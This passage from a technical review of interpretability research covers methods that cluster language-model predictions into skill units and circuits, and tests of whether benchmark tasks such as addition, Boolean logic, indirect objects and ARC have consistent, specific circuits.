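The atoms are evidently connected to these behaviors, which is a stronger result than finding clusters that merely look coherent. The increase in bulleted lists is the best evidence. Low rates are more ambiguous, since a large enough change to the weights can damage a model's overall performance, and the model with the yes/no atom did become incoherent at high strengths. An atom's coherence score was also a poor guide to how much it changed behavior. The bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest scores of the five and by far the largest effect. If researchers kept only the atoms with the most similar gradients, they could discard atoms that matter for behavior.

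### Sudden changes beneath a smooth curve

If most predictions use several skills, the loss on a single token can also be an average over several jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate them with a method called POLCA. Between two saved versions of a model, its weights move some distance in many directions at once. For each direction b and token x, POLCA estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along b:

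change ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

A further term corrects for curvature. They use the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at various points in training. For each direction, they cluster the tokens separately by how each token's share of the loss changed over time, so a token can belong to different clusters in different directions.

One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. To get the tens digit of 457 + 168, the model has to add 5 and 6 and the 1 carried from the ones column. Predicting that digit involves a skill specific to its position and the more general skill of carrying. Clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions but not carrying, and no cluster was more than 51 percent carries. With POLCA, the best cluster was 97 percent carries.

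POLCA has more chances to produce a good cluster, because it makes a new set of clusters for every direction. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since one of the first two directions already gave a cluster with 90 percent carries. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA also found grammatical groups, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

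Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that models go through many breakthroughs that the average loss conceals, and that a model either knows a concept or doesn't, "with little middle ground". The evidence that these breakthroughs are abrupt is weaker than the evidence that the skills are separate. They date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, but even a gradual curve has such a moment. By this measure, 35.5 percent of POLCA's clusters had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had leveled off, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. This shows that learning continued after the ordinary loss leveled off, but the case for abruptness depends on the shapes of the curves. For each direction, the method also discards the tokens on which that direction raised the loss, which were nearly half of the tokens in the addition experiment.

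A sudden drop in loss can also hide gradual learning. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly developed useful internal features while still performing poorly, then mastered the whole task at once. The sudden improvement in that case did not come from learning a single indivisible skill.

### Skills that depend on other skills

In the original model, quanta are independent, so frequency alone determines the order in which they are learned. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, changed the parity task so that some problems build on others. Their networks learned four simple problems, each the parity of four bits, and a composite problem, the parity of all sixteen bits.

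When the training data contained all five problems in equal proportions, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one within two billion samples. When it contained only the composite problem, none of 40 did, even though that problem's share of the data had risen from 20 to 100 percent. A network that already knows the four simple parities only has to combine four results, whereas one that doesn't has to find the right sixteen bits at once. The paper describes the task as contrived and does not establish how strong such effects are in real data.

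Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build this dependence into the theory. They estimate the time needed to learn a quantum q as

T_q ∝ κ_q(I) / p_q

where p_q is the share of examples that need it, as before, and κ_q(I) is its difficulty for a model that has already learned the set of quanta I. A rare skill can therefore come before a common one if the model already has most of what it requires.

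They tested this on parity problems arranged in a tree, where each "child" problem's answer combines its parent's answer with one new parity. When child problems appeared 1.1 times as often as their parents, networks learned the parents first. When they appeared five times as often, networks learned most of the children first, apparently by solving them directly without using the parent's answer. The functions to learn were identical in both cases, but a child problem was a small addition to an existing skill under one training mixture and a separate skill under the other. This makes it harder to argue that such units belong to the problem itself.

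Real language models nevertheless learn skills in a fairly regular order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, throughout training on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks. For example, a simple task might be turning "run" into "running", and a composite task might be turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and composites mostly came after their components. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last.

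This supports the idea of a common sequence, but only when learning is measured by a fixed accuracy threshold. Liu and colleagues also recorded when a model reached a certain fraction of its own best accuracy, and by that measure the order was not consistent. The two measures would give nearly the same time for each task if models learned it in one sharp jump and mastered it. Some of the disagreement could come from tasks that a model never mastered, which the fixed threshold places together at the end. The tasks are also hand-made, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that they match the smallest units of a model's computation.

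### Skills without parts of their own

Even if a skill is a real unit of learning, it need not have its own attention heads or neurons. In a second experiment, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two unrelated composite problems, each with its own simple parts. They then kept removing the neurons that mattered least for one composite problem, as long as a little retraining could restore performance on it. Often, they could also recover some performance on the other problem. The two were more entangled in some training runs than in others, although the data and the skills were the same.

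They found something similar in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. They removed part of the model and retrained the rest on Python code. Removing the neurons with the lowest attribution scores for Python initially worked better than removing neurons at random, but the advantage disappeared after moderate retraining. This doesn't prove that individual skills are spread out, because retraining can rebuild skills as well as reveal them, and "Python" covers far more than one quantum. But it is a reason to doubt that a coherent cluster of behavior will come with a compact circuit. Unlike a method that lists important components, QDG can tolerate such spreading because it compares directions across all the weights.

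### Recovering units from a training run

Minniti and colleagues came closest to directly testing the quanta hypothesis, using a task simple enough for people to know what the units might be. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 examples to write numbers in English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. At each stage of training, they estimated how much the weight update helped each prediction by multiplying the gradient for that prediction by the gradient for the whole training set. They then broke these estimates down into candidate quanta, each with a list of the predictions that use it and a curve showing when the model learned it.

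They used these candidates to build a second, more transparent model with 35.7 percent of the transformer's parameters. Given the same preceding words, it predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7 percent of the time. Rarer candidates tended to come later, and learning remained visibly steplike, although the fitting procedure required neither.

Some of the discreteness comes from the procedure, because each prediction either uses a candidate or doesn't. The number of candidates depends on a threshold, since the procedure stops when the next candidate would explain less than a set share of the record. A threshold of 3 percent gave 13 candidates, and a finer analysis used 22.

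When Minniti and colleagues deleted connections between candidates, the transparent model performed much worse, which shows that the connections matter in that model. They leave open whether the original transformer contains the same connections and whether a new training run would yield the same candidates. They have not yet applied the method to natural language, where nobody has a list of the right answers.

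## Later clusterings: automatic feature circuits and susceptibility clusters

Quanta Discovery from Gradients produced lists of predictions but did not explain how the model made them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) addressed this by clustering text from The Pile and then finding a circuit for each cluster, without anyone naming a task. They found thousands of circuits for Pythia-70M, the same small model that Michaud and colleagues had used.

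### Circuits made of features

These circuits consist of features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite the model's activity x at one place as a sum with few active terms:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, or feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the current input. Most f are zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance, and they stay in the circuits as parts that nobody can interpret.

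Raters found the features in a circuit for subject–verb agreement easier to interpret than the neurons in a comparable circuit, giving them average scores of 62 and 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The feature circuits were also smaller. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

The agreement circuits in Pythia-70M also fit the suggestion that the subject's distance from the verb divides the two groups of templates that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, although the model and the parts are different. The circuits for "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars", which both separate the subject from its verb, shared over 85 percent of their features. They overlapped less with the circuits for sentences in which the subject comes right before the verb.

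### From raw text to a circuit

The automatic pipeline has four steps:

1. Select tokens that the model predicts correctly and with confidence, meaning a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats depending on the experiment. Discard a token if the same pair of words, the last word of the context and the answer, has already occurred in the text.
2. Describe each prediction with a list of numbers. Marks and colleagues tried the model's activity, the activity of the features, the estimated effect of either on the right answer, and the gradients that Michaud and colleagues had used.
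3. Cluster the lists. For most of the descriptions, they applied spectral clustering to 8,192 predictions. For gradients, they used 100,000 predictions, compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers, and applied k-means.
4. For each cluster, estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the log-probability of the right token. Average over the cluster and keep the features and connections whose effects exceed a threshold.

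The researcher still decides which predictions are eligible, what makes two of them similar, and how strong an effect has to be to count, even though nobody names a behavior. Marks and colleagues chose the number of clusters that gave the most clusters with more than one context. This rule is definite but has no obvious connection to how many mechanisms the model has.

The last step also works without the matched prompts that hand-written tasks provide, because ordinary text has no natural counterpart to patch in. A cluster's circuit therefore includes whatever helps predict the token, even if it is unrelated to the pattern people notice in the cluster.

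### Two clusters with more than one mechanism

Cluster 382 consists of number sequences in which the model must supply the next number, as in "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", where the answer is "4". Its circuit contains narrow induction features, which detect that a particular number followed the same word earlier and retrieve that number. It also contains general succession features, which increment many different numbers and letters. Both kinds feed into features in layer 5 that promote one specific successor, such as "4" after "3".

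The filter in the first step was supposed to remove induction, but it kept these examples because "Chapter 4" had never occurred in the text, so copying alone could not supply the answer. The model still used induction to find the "3". Filtering out induction by its inputs and outputs therefore left in examples that rely on the same mechanism.

In cluster 475, the answer is always "to" before a verb. The circuit first detects words such as "remember" and "require", which often take an infinitive, and then divides into two paths. One path handles words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other handles cases where an object comes between the word and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both paths affect the output in layer 5 without fully merging.

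Marks and colleagues describe each cluster as a union of distinct mechanisms that had looked like one mechanism. Researchers could probably divide cluster 475 into two kinds of sentence and find a circuit for each, but they could not divide cluster 382 this way because retrieving the last number and incrementing it are both parts of the same prediction.

The circuits also show only the features and connections that pass a chosen threshold. Marks and colleagues used thresholds of 0.4 for features and 0.04 for connections in the first circuit, and 0.25 and 0.001 in the second. A high threshold makes a circuit readable but can leave out a lot. Their 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause, which they kept small enough to label by hand, had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

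Marks and colleagues support their clusters and circuits with examples, and call evaluating them "an important open problem". Later researchers have tried to test their own clusterings more systematically. Rai and colleagues compared clusters within a task with random groups. Others have compared clusters across methods and model sizes, or changed the model's activity to see whether the members of a cluster respond alike.

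### Measuring how a component responds to a token

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, cluster tokens by how the model's components would respond if each token became slightly more common in the training data. They measure this response with susceptibility, a quantity from physics that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, adapted to language models. For a component C and a token y that follows the context x, it is

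χ_C(x, y) = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

Here w is the model's weights, ℓ_xy is the loss on this token, L is the average loss on all text, and φ_C is the change in L when only the weights in C move away from their trained values. Gordon and colleagues estimate the covariance from many slightly altered copies of the model. They make these copies by continuing to train the original model with random noise added at each step and a pull toward the original weights.

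Suppose three equally likely changes to C raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on one token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 more than that. The covariance of these two sets of numbers is the mean of their products minus the product of their means, or 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Changing C raises the loss on this token more than the average loss, so C probably helps the model predict it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) accordingly associates a negative value with a component that promotes y after x, and a positive value with one that suppresses it.

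The connection to training data comes from each altered copy's probability, which depends on the training loss. Giving the token slightly more weight, h, changes that loss from L to L + h(ℓ_xy − L). Copies that do unusually badly on the token become less likely, so the expected value of φ_C shifts in proportion to −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

### Why similar predictions should lie close together

Each token in context has one susceptibility per component, or 32 for Pythia-14M, a smaller model in the same family. Gordon and colleagues treat these numbers as coordinates and argue that tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar coordinates.

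Imagine a table with the true probability of every next token after every context. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into patterns that each link some contexts with some continuations. Gordon and colleagues call the patterns modes and show that

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − χ̄

where χ_xy is the token's list of susceptibilities. The sum runs over pairs of a context pattern α and a continuation pattern β. The number s_αβ measures how strongly a pair accounts for y following x, and depends only on the text. The list χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. If two tokens have similar values of s, their susceptibilities must also be similar.

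Their toy example has three equally common contexts that end in a period. A capitalized word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and each follows the third half the time. The table of these probabilities has two modes. One covers both continuations together, and the other contrasts capitalized words with newlines and doesn't involve the third context. A model that learned only the first mode would give the two continuations similar susceptibilities, while a model that also learned the contrast could separate them. Pythia-14M has separate clusters for capitalized words and newlines after a period.

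The argument doesn't work in reverse, because two tokens can lie close together either when the model can't distinguish their patterns or when it responds to different patterns in similar ways. Nobody has the full table for real text, so the claim that a particular cluster corresponds to a mode is a hypothesis.

### 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of The Pile, or 780,000 in total. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbors, with stronger links between closer ones. A good cluster in such a network has low conductance:

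conductance = weight of links leaving the set / total weight of links attached to its members

If the links attached to a set's members have a total weight of 100 and the links that leave the set have a weight of 10, the conductance is 0.1. To find sets with low conductance, the algorithm starts from a random token and ranks other tokens by how often a random walk from it would visit them. It cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest, removes the resulting cluster from the possible starting points, and repeats. It rejects sets that have fewer than 20 tokens or contain more than 99 percent of the tokens the walk reached.

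The researchers don't specify the number of clusters, but their settings affect it. For instance, they tuned the walk to reach about 10,000 tokens, which limits how large a cluster can be. They report that reasonable variations in the settings don't change the results much. The procedure found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens, so the clusters contain at most about 64 percent of the sample. Many of the other tokens lie in a dense central region that the algorithm is designed to discard.

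Some clusters separate uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names "h", "u", "y", "o" and "w" after a multiplication sign, or "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues checked 30 examples from each of twelve clusters. More than 90 percent of the examples fit the cluster's theme in seven clusters, and fewer than 75 percent did in only one.

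The choice of 13 sources, and of sampling them equally, also affected which behaviors the method could find, so a different selection of text would have produced different clusters from the same model. One source consists of computer-generated mathematics problems, and the method found separate clusters for exponents of 2, exponents of 3 and higher exponents. Another contains emails from the energy company Enron, and two of the 510 clusters consist of the word "Enron" in email addresses.

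The clusters also depended on how the weights were perturbed. The original method uses altered copies of the model that tend to keep the loss low. As a check, Gordon and colleagues replaced these with copies made by adding plain random noise to the weights. The same model and tokens then gave 288 clusters, which no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. They take this as evidence that the original method captures more of the model's structure. That is plausible, since the noise version distinguished less between components, but they acknowledge that there is no clear measure of which clusters are better.

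### Agreement with features and with larger models

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, because no autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on the predicted token in at least 80 percent of the cluster's sampled examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 percent) had a matching feature. Most matching features were active on less than 5 percent of examples from other clusters. They warn against giving the match rate too much weight, partly because several features can be active on one token, while their method puts each token in only one cluster.

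The comparison also calls for caution because susceptibility concerns how the model predicts y from the words before it, while the features are taken at the position of y itself, after the model has read it. A feature that only detects the word "and" could therefore match a cluster of predictions of "and". One feature does match four separate clusters of "and". Another matches the variable "v" after "Let", the LaTeX command "usepackage" and part of the Enron email addresses, which have no obvious mechanism in common.

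The clusters also held together in larger models. Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the network of tokens using susceptibilities from five other Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. But they found only 241 to 358 clusters when they searched the larger models directly. They suggest that larger models may respond to more patterns at once, and that susceptibilities may be harder to estimate in them.

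Random sets are an easy baseline to beat. Most of Michaud and colleagues' clusters consist of predictions of a single token, as do many of Gordon and colleagues'. Predictions of the same token might be close together in any competent model. A stricter baseline would use random sets with the same predicted tokens as the real clusters but different contexts. If the real clusters still had much lower conductance, their persistence could not be due to the tokens alone.

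### Shared units or shared text

Gradients, susceptibilities and autoencoders all pick up regularities such as the closing tags of web pages or the steps of a list, which makes it less likely that these clusters are artifacts of one algorithm. But all three methods are applied to models trained on The Pile, which contains these regularities whether or not a model processes them as units, so the agreement could come from the data.

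Gordon and colleagues' theory makes the two explanations hard to separate. In their formula, the text determines the values of s, and the model determines the responses. Several models could therefore produce similar clusters by responding to the same patterns in the text, even if they use different mechanisms. Gordon and colleagues describe the result in larger models as evidence of structure in the data that those models also learn to respond to, which is a weaker claim than saying the models contain the same parts.

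The clusters still give information that the text alone doesn't, because tokens that follow a pattern can separate only if the model is sensitive to that pattern. To find out whether the clusters also correspond to separate mechanisms, researchers could find a circuit for each use of the asterisk and test it on the other use. They could also change the training data and test whether components respond as the susceptibilities predict, since *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to link changes in data to changes in a model's structure.

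### When meaning and mechanism come apart

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) cluster many answers to the same prompt to avoid differences between source texts. They sampled 500 different answers from the language model Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They used an embedding model to represent each answer's meaning, and an attribution vector to record how much each feature active in the question raised or lowered the scores of the answer's tokens, averaged over the whole answer.

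Their algorithm looks for a few clusters whose members are similar in both respects, by minimizing

H + β[γ D_meaning + (1 − γ) D_mechanism]

The two D terms measure how far answers lie from the centers of their clusters. H measures how much information it takes to identify an answer's cluster, so it penalizes having many clusters. The researcher sets γ, which balances meaning against mechanism, and β, which determines how finely the answers are divided.

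For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", the model named many different artists, often inventing the attribution. At a low β of 0.5, the answers formed three clusters that differed in style rather than in the artist named. Answers in one cluster named a solo singer in a particular format, those in another named a group and described it, and those in the third used less formatting. Raising β to 0.75 produced five clusters and raising it to 1.0 produced nine, so the same 500 answers could count as three behaviors or nine, depending on β.

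Style may have dominated partly because of how Cho and colleagues averaged the attributions. In an answer such as "The song 'If God Was One of Us' was performed by Gloria Gaynor", most tokens repeat the question or supply the format, and only the last few name the artist. Clustering the attribution vectors for the name alone might have grouped the answers differently.

Cho and colleagues compared their method with k-means on meaning alone and k-means on mechanism alone, and reported a lower combined error in 94 percent of settings. This comparison is hard to interpret. At one setting, their method left essentially all the answers to each question in one cluster and had a mechanism error of 18.9. K-means on mechanism alone divided the answers further but had an error of 45.1. A finer division should reduce the error, so the gap probably arises because Cho and colleagues compute cluster centers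 with medians, which suit their error measure, while k-means uses averages.

Their steering experiment is more informative. They took the five or ten features with the largest attributions for each cluster's most central answer, turned them up or down in the model, and measured how the scores of the cluster's other answers changed. If the answers share a mechanism, stronger steering toward the central answer should raise all their scores. For clusters based on both meaning and mechanism, the average rank correlation between steering strength and the change in score was 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings. It was 0.10 to 0.22 when the features came from a random answer in the same cluster.

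For clusters based on meaning alone, the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.05. Full-strength steering toward the central answer lowered the cluster's scores in all nine settings, and steering away from it lowered them in eight. Answers with similar meanings evidently did not depend on the same features in the same way.

The positive result for the joint clusters is partly expected, because the algorithm had already grouped answers with similar attributions. It does confirm that these attributions, which are linear estimates, predict some of what happens when researchers change the features. But the correlations are modest, and Cho and colleagues note that successful steering doesn't rule out that other features could produce the same effect.

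## Benchmark tasks as units: six tasks in five models

Most evaluations of language models use benchmarks as their units, rather than clusters or sentence templates. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and they divide ability by subject, difficulty or answer format. The people who drew up these categories were not trying to match a model's internal mechanisms. If the categories matched anyway, researchers could find one circuit for each and assemble a map of the model's abilities.

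### How benchmarks divide ability

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) contains 7,787 grade-school science questions in an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) put a question in the Challenge Set only if two simple algorithms both got it wrong, one that retrieved relevant text and one that used how often words occur together. The division reflects what was hard for those two programs in 2018, and a language model might well answer questions from both sets in the same way.

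ARC is also one of the four tasks in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, along with indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions about the color of an object. Mueller and colleagues wanted a range of reasoning types, difficulty levels and answer formats. They chose indirect object identification and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not. They analyze the two halves of ARC separately because models do much better on one than on the other (Llama-3.1-8B answers 93 percent of the easy questions and 79 percent of the hard ones). These reasons are sensible for a benchmark that compares methods on common material, but none concerns how a model does the tasks. The tasks also overlap by design, since the color questions isolate the skill of answering in multiple-choice format, which ARC requires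 too.

Other researchers have automated the division. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, build a tree of capabilities for a benchmark in four steps:

1. A language model describes the capability that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers.
3. K-means divides the questions into clusters by these numbers, then divides each cluster again, down to single questions.
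4. A language model summarizes the descriptions in each cluster to give it a name.

The tree can reveal differences that an overall score hides. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1 percent of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1 percent of those about analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry. However, the evaluated model affects only the accuracy at each branch, not the shape of the tree, so two models that solve the problems in completely different ways would get the same list of capabilities.

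In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and contextual recall, and generated 2,000 questions for each. For each ability, they set the 1.024 percent of MLP weights that mattered most to zero and measured how much of the model's above-chance score on each benchmark was lost. Most benchmarks depended on several abilities, and a benchmark's label often poorly indicated which ones. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on the weights for temporal and commonsense reasoning than on those for deduction.

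But the abilities are also labels that people chose, and the weights selected for one may serve many others. Removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score by 4 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and by 24 percent on NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions. Kim and colleagues had experts confirm that the questions for each ability matched their label, but that check did not cover the weights.

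### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether benchmark tasks have circuits of their own. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers ("Compute: 47 + 63 =")
- evaluating Boolean logic ("Evaluate: true and (false or true) =")
- identifying the indirect object
- CopyColors, MIB's multiple-choice questions about colors
- ARC Easy
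- ARC Challenge

The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. For each task, the study used 1,000 examples to find circuits and 200 others to measure the effect of removing them.

They ran every analysis at two levels of detail. At the coarser level, a circuit consists of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of these components. At the finer level, a circuit consists of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons.

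In the main experiments, they scored every part on each example and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contains the parts that appear in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. A task's circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across its examples, which Li and Subramani measure as

reuse = average of (parts of the example's circuit that are in the task's circuit / all parts of the example's circuit)

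A circuit is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit does:

specificity gap for task A = (drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without each of the other five circuits)

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 25 points on average, the gap is 35 points. They also measured necessity, which is the difference between the accuracy lost by removing the circuit and the accuracy lost by removing a random set of parts of the same number and type, divided by the model's original accuracy.

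Li and Subramani scored the parts with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). RelP also multiplies a change in activity by a gradient, but it computes the gradient more simply, for instance by treating attention patterns as constants. They got similar results when they replaced the removed parts' activity with an average instead of zero.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
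|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples of a task but barely specific to the task. Removing the circuit for Boolean logic damages addition about as much as removing the addition circuit does. Neuron circuits are more specific, but very few of the neurons that matter on one example matter on most of the others.

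### Why the coarse circuits look alike

Much of the result for heads and MLP blocks comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and an example's circuit has 24 parts. On addition problems, an average of 23.7 of those parts were MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks. When nearly every circuit includes nearly every MLP block, reuse has to be high and the circuits have to be similar. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects could be identical.

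Zeroing most of a model's MLP blocks probably ruins it for any purpose, so a gap of zero is unsurprising at this circuit size. A circuit that contains all of a model's MLP blocks also compromises the test of necessity, because none are left for the random set and the comparison partly measures how much MLP blocks matter in general.

Smaller circuits only partly avoid the problem. With the top 5 percent of parts, the gaps were still mostly close to zero. With the top 1 percent, which is two or three parts in the Gemma models, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Addition was also the exception when Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits and removed only the parts that one had and the other lacked. The parts exclusive to addition accounted for 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive parts reduced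 accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

RelP chose fewer MLP blocks. Its average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points; in the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. RelP's circuits were also barely more necessary than random parts, so they provide little evidence for or against specificity.

### Why the neurons vary

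A reuse of 4 percent is well above chance. If each example's top 10 percent were chosen at random, a neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 example circuits, and almost none would appear in 500 or more. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit had 2,242 neurons.

Low reuse also doesn't show that the model has a different mechanism for each example. Nikankin and colleagues found arithmetic neurons that each respond only to a range of results. Such a neuron may matter for every sum in its range and still matter for far fewer than half the examples. One procedure made of many such neurons would look inconsistent by this measure.

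The neuron circuit for the indirect-object task passed neither test of importance, since removing it left the model's accuracy unchanged. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, they found 256 features common to at least half of the prompts, and removing them left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing each prompt's own top features, however, lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, a very large drop. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The requirement that a part recur across examples had therefore excluded the parts that did the task.

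Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was higher for features (17.3 percent) than for neurons (9.4 percent), mostly because features had much higher reuse on addition. The specificity gaps were nearly equal. Switching from neurons to features, a supposedly more natural unit, did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific.

### What a task label predicts

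Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task in the same model. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the average overlap was 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks, such as addition and Boolean logic, were more alike, with an average overlap of 0.56.

The method used to find a circuit is therefore a better guide to its parts than the task is. Two published circuits for "addition" may have little in common if different methods produced them, and circuits for two different tasks may look related just because the same method produced both. The many MLP blocks in the Gemma circuits raise the figure of 0.56, but they don't explain the whole difference. In the Llama and Qwen models, nearly half of the parts in any two tasks' EAP-IG circuits were common to both.

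The label still has some influence. With the method held fixed, related tasks had the most similar circuits. The two halves of ARC overlapped by 0.76 to 0.96, and RelP's circuits for CopyColors and ARC, both multiple-choice tasks, overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86. The method also matters less for neurons. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16 on average, while circuits for different tasks averaged at most 0.12.

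### Which tasks share neurons

Only ARC Easy and ARC Challenge had neuron circuits that overlapped substantially. Their overlap scores were between 0.35 and 0.56, depending on the model and method, and no other pair of tasks scored above 0.19. By this measure, ARC's division by difficulty does not correspond to separate sets of neurons.

The circuit sizes suggest that the two ARC tasks are even more closely related. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit for ARC Challenge has about 173 neurons and its circuit for ARC Easy has about 460. Sets of these sizes can overlap by at most 0.38, so an overlap of 0.35 or more means that over 90 percent of the Challenge neurons are also in the Easy circuit. Harder questions did not involve a separate set of neurons that recurred across examples.

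For other pairs, differences in circuit size make a low overlap hard to interpret. The CopyColors circuit in the same model has about 6,874 neurons, so even if it contained all 173 of the ARC Challenge neurons, the overlap would be under 0.03. A low overlap therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the same neurons to choose an answer letter in both tasks.

The ARC circuits may mostly turn a chosen answer into its letter. The corrupted prompts for ARC and CopyColors contain the same question with the answer options in a different order. Parts that recall the relevant science may behave similarly in both versions, whereas parts that track which letter goes with the right answer have to change. The 173 neurons probably don't hold enough science to answer the exam questions, but they could be important for producing the letter. Corrupted prompts that changed the scientific content could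 reveal a different circuit and a different relationship between the two halves.

### When shared parts are real reuse

A lack of specificity is a defect only if tasks should have separate circuits. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general operations and use them for many purposes, which would make the shared parts worth studying in their own right. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 parts, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads directed 76 percent of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, where attention often goes by default. Another attended to digits in addition problems, truth values in Boolean expressions and names in indirect-object prompts. This head could be performing the same useful operation on different kinds of input.

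Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had already proposed this kind of reuse in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the indirect-object task with one in which GPT-2 Medium reads about, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's color. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. The repeated word is a name to avoid in the indirect-object task and the object to look for in the color task.

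GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 percent of the color questions correctly. The inhibition heads that suppress the wrong name in the indirect-object task were active, but they attended to all the colors instead of only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues intervened on three of these heads and on one other head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. When they forced all four to attend to the wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

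Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers supplied information about which colors were wrong. Redirecting only the head that lowers scores brought accuracy to 78.1 percent. More informatively, the heads that copy the answer then paid less attention to the wrong colors, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. The connection between inhibiting and copying worked on a task where the model had not been using it properly.

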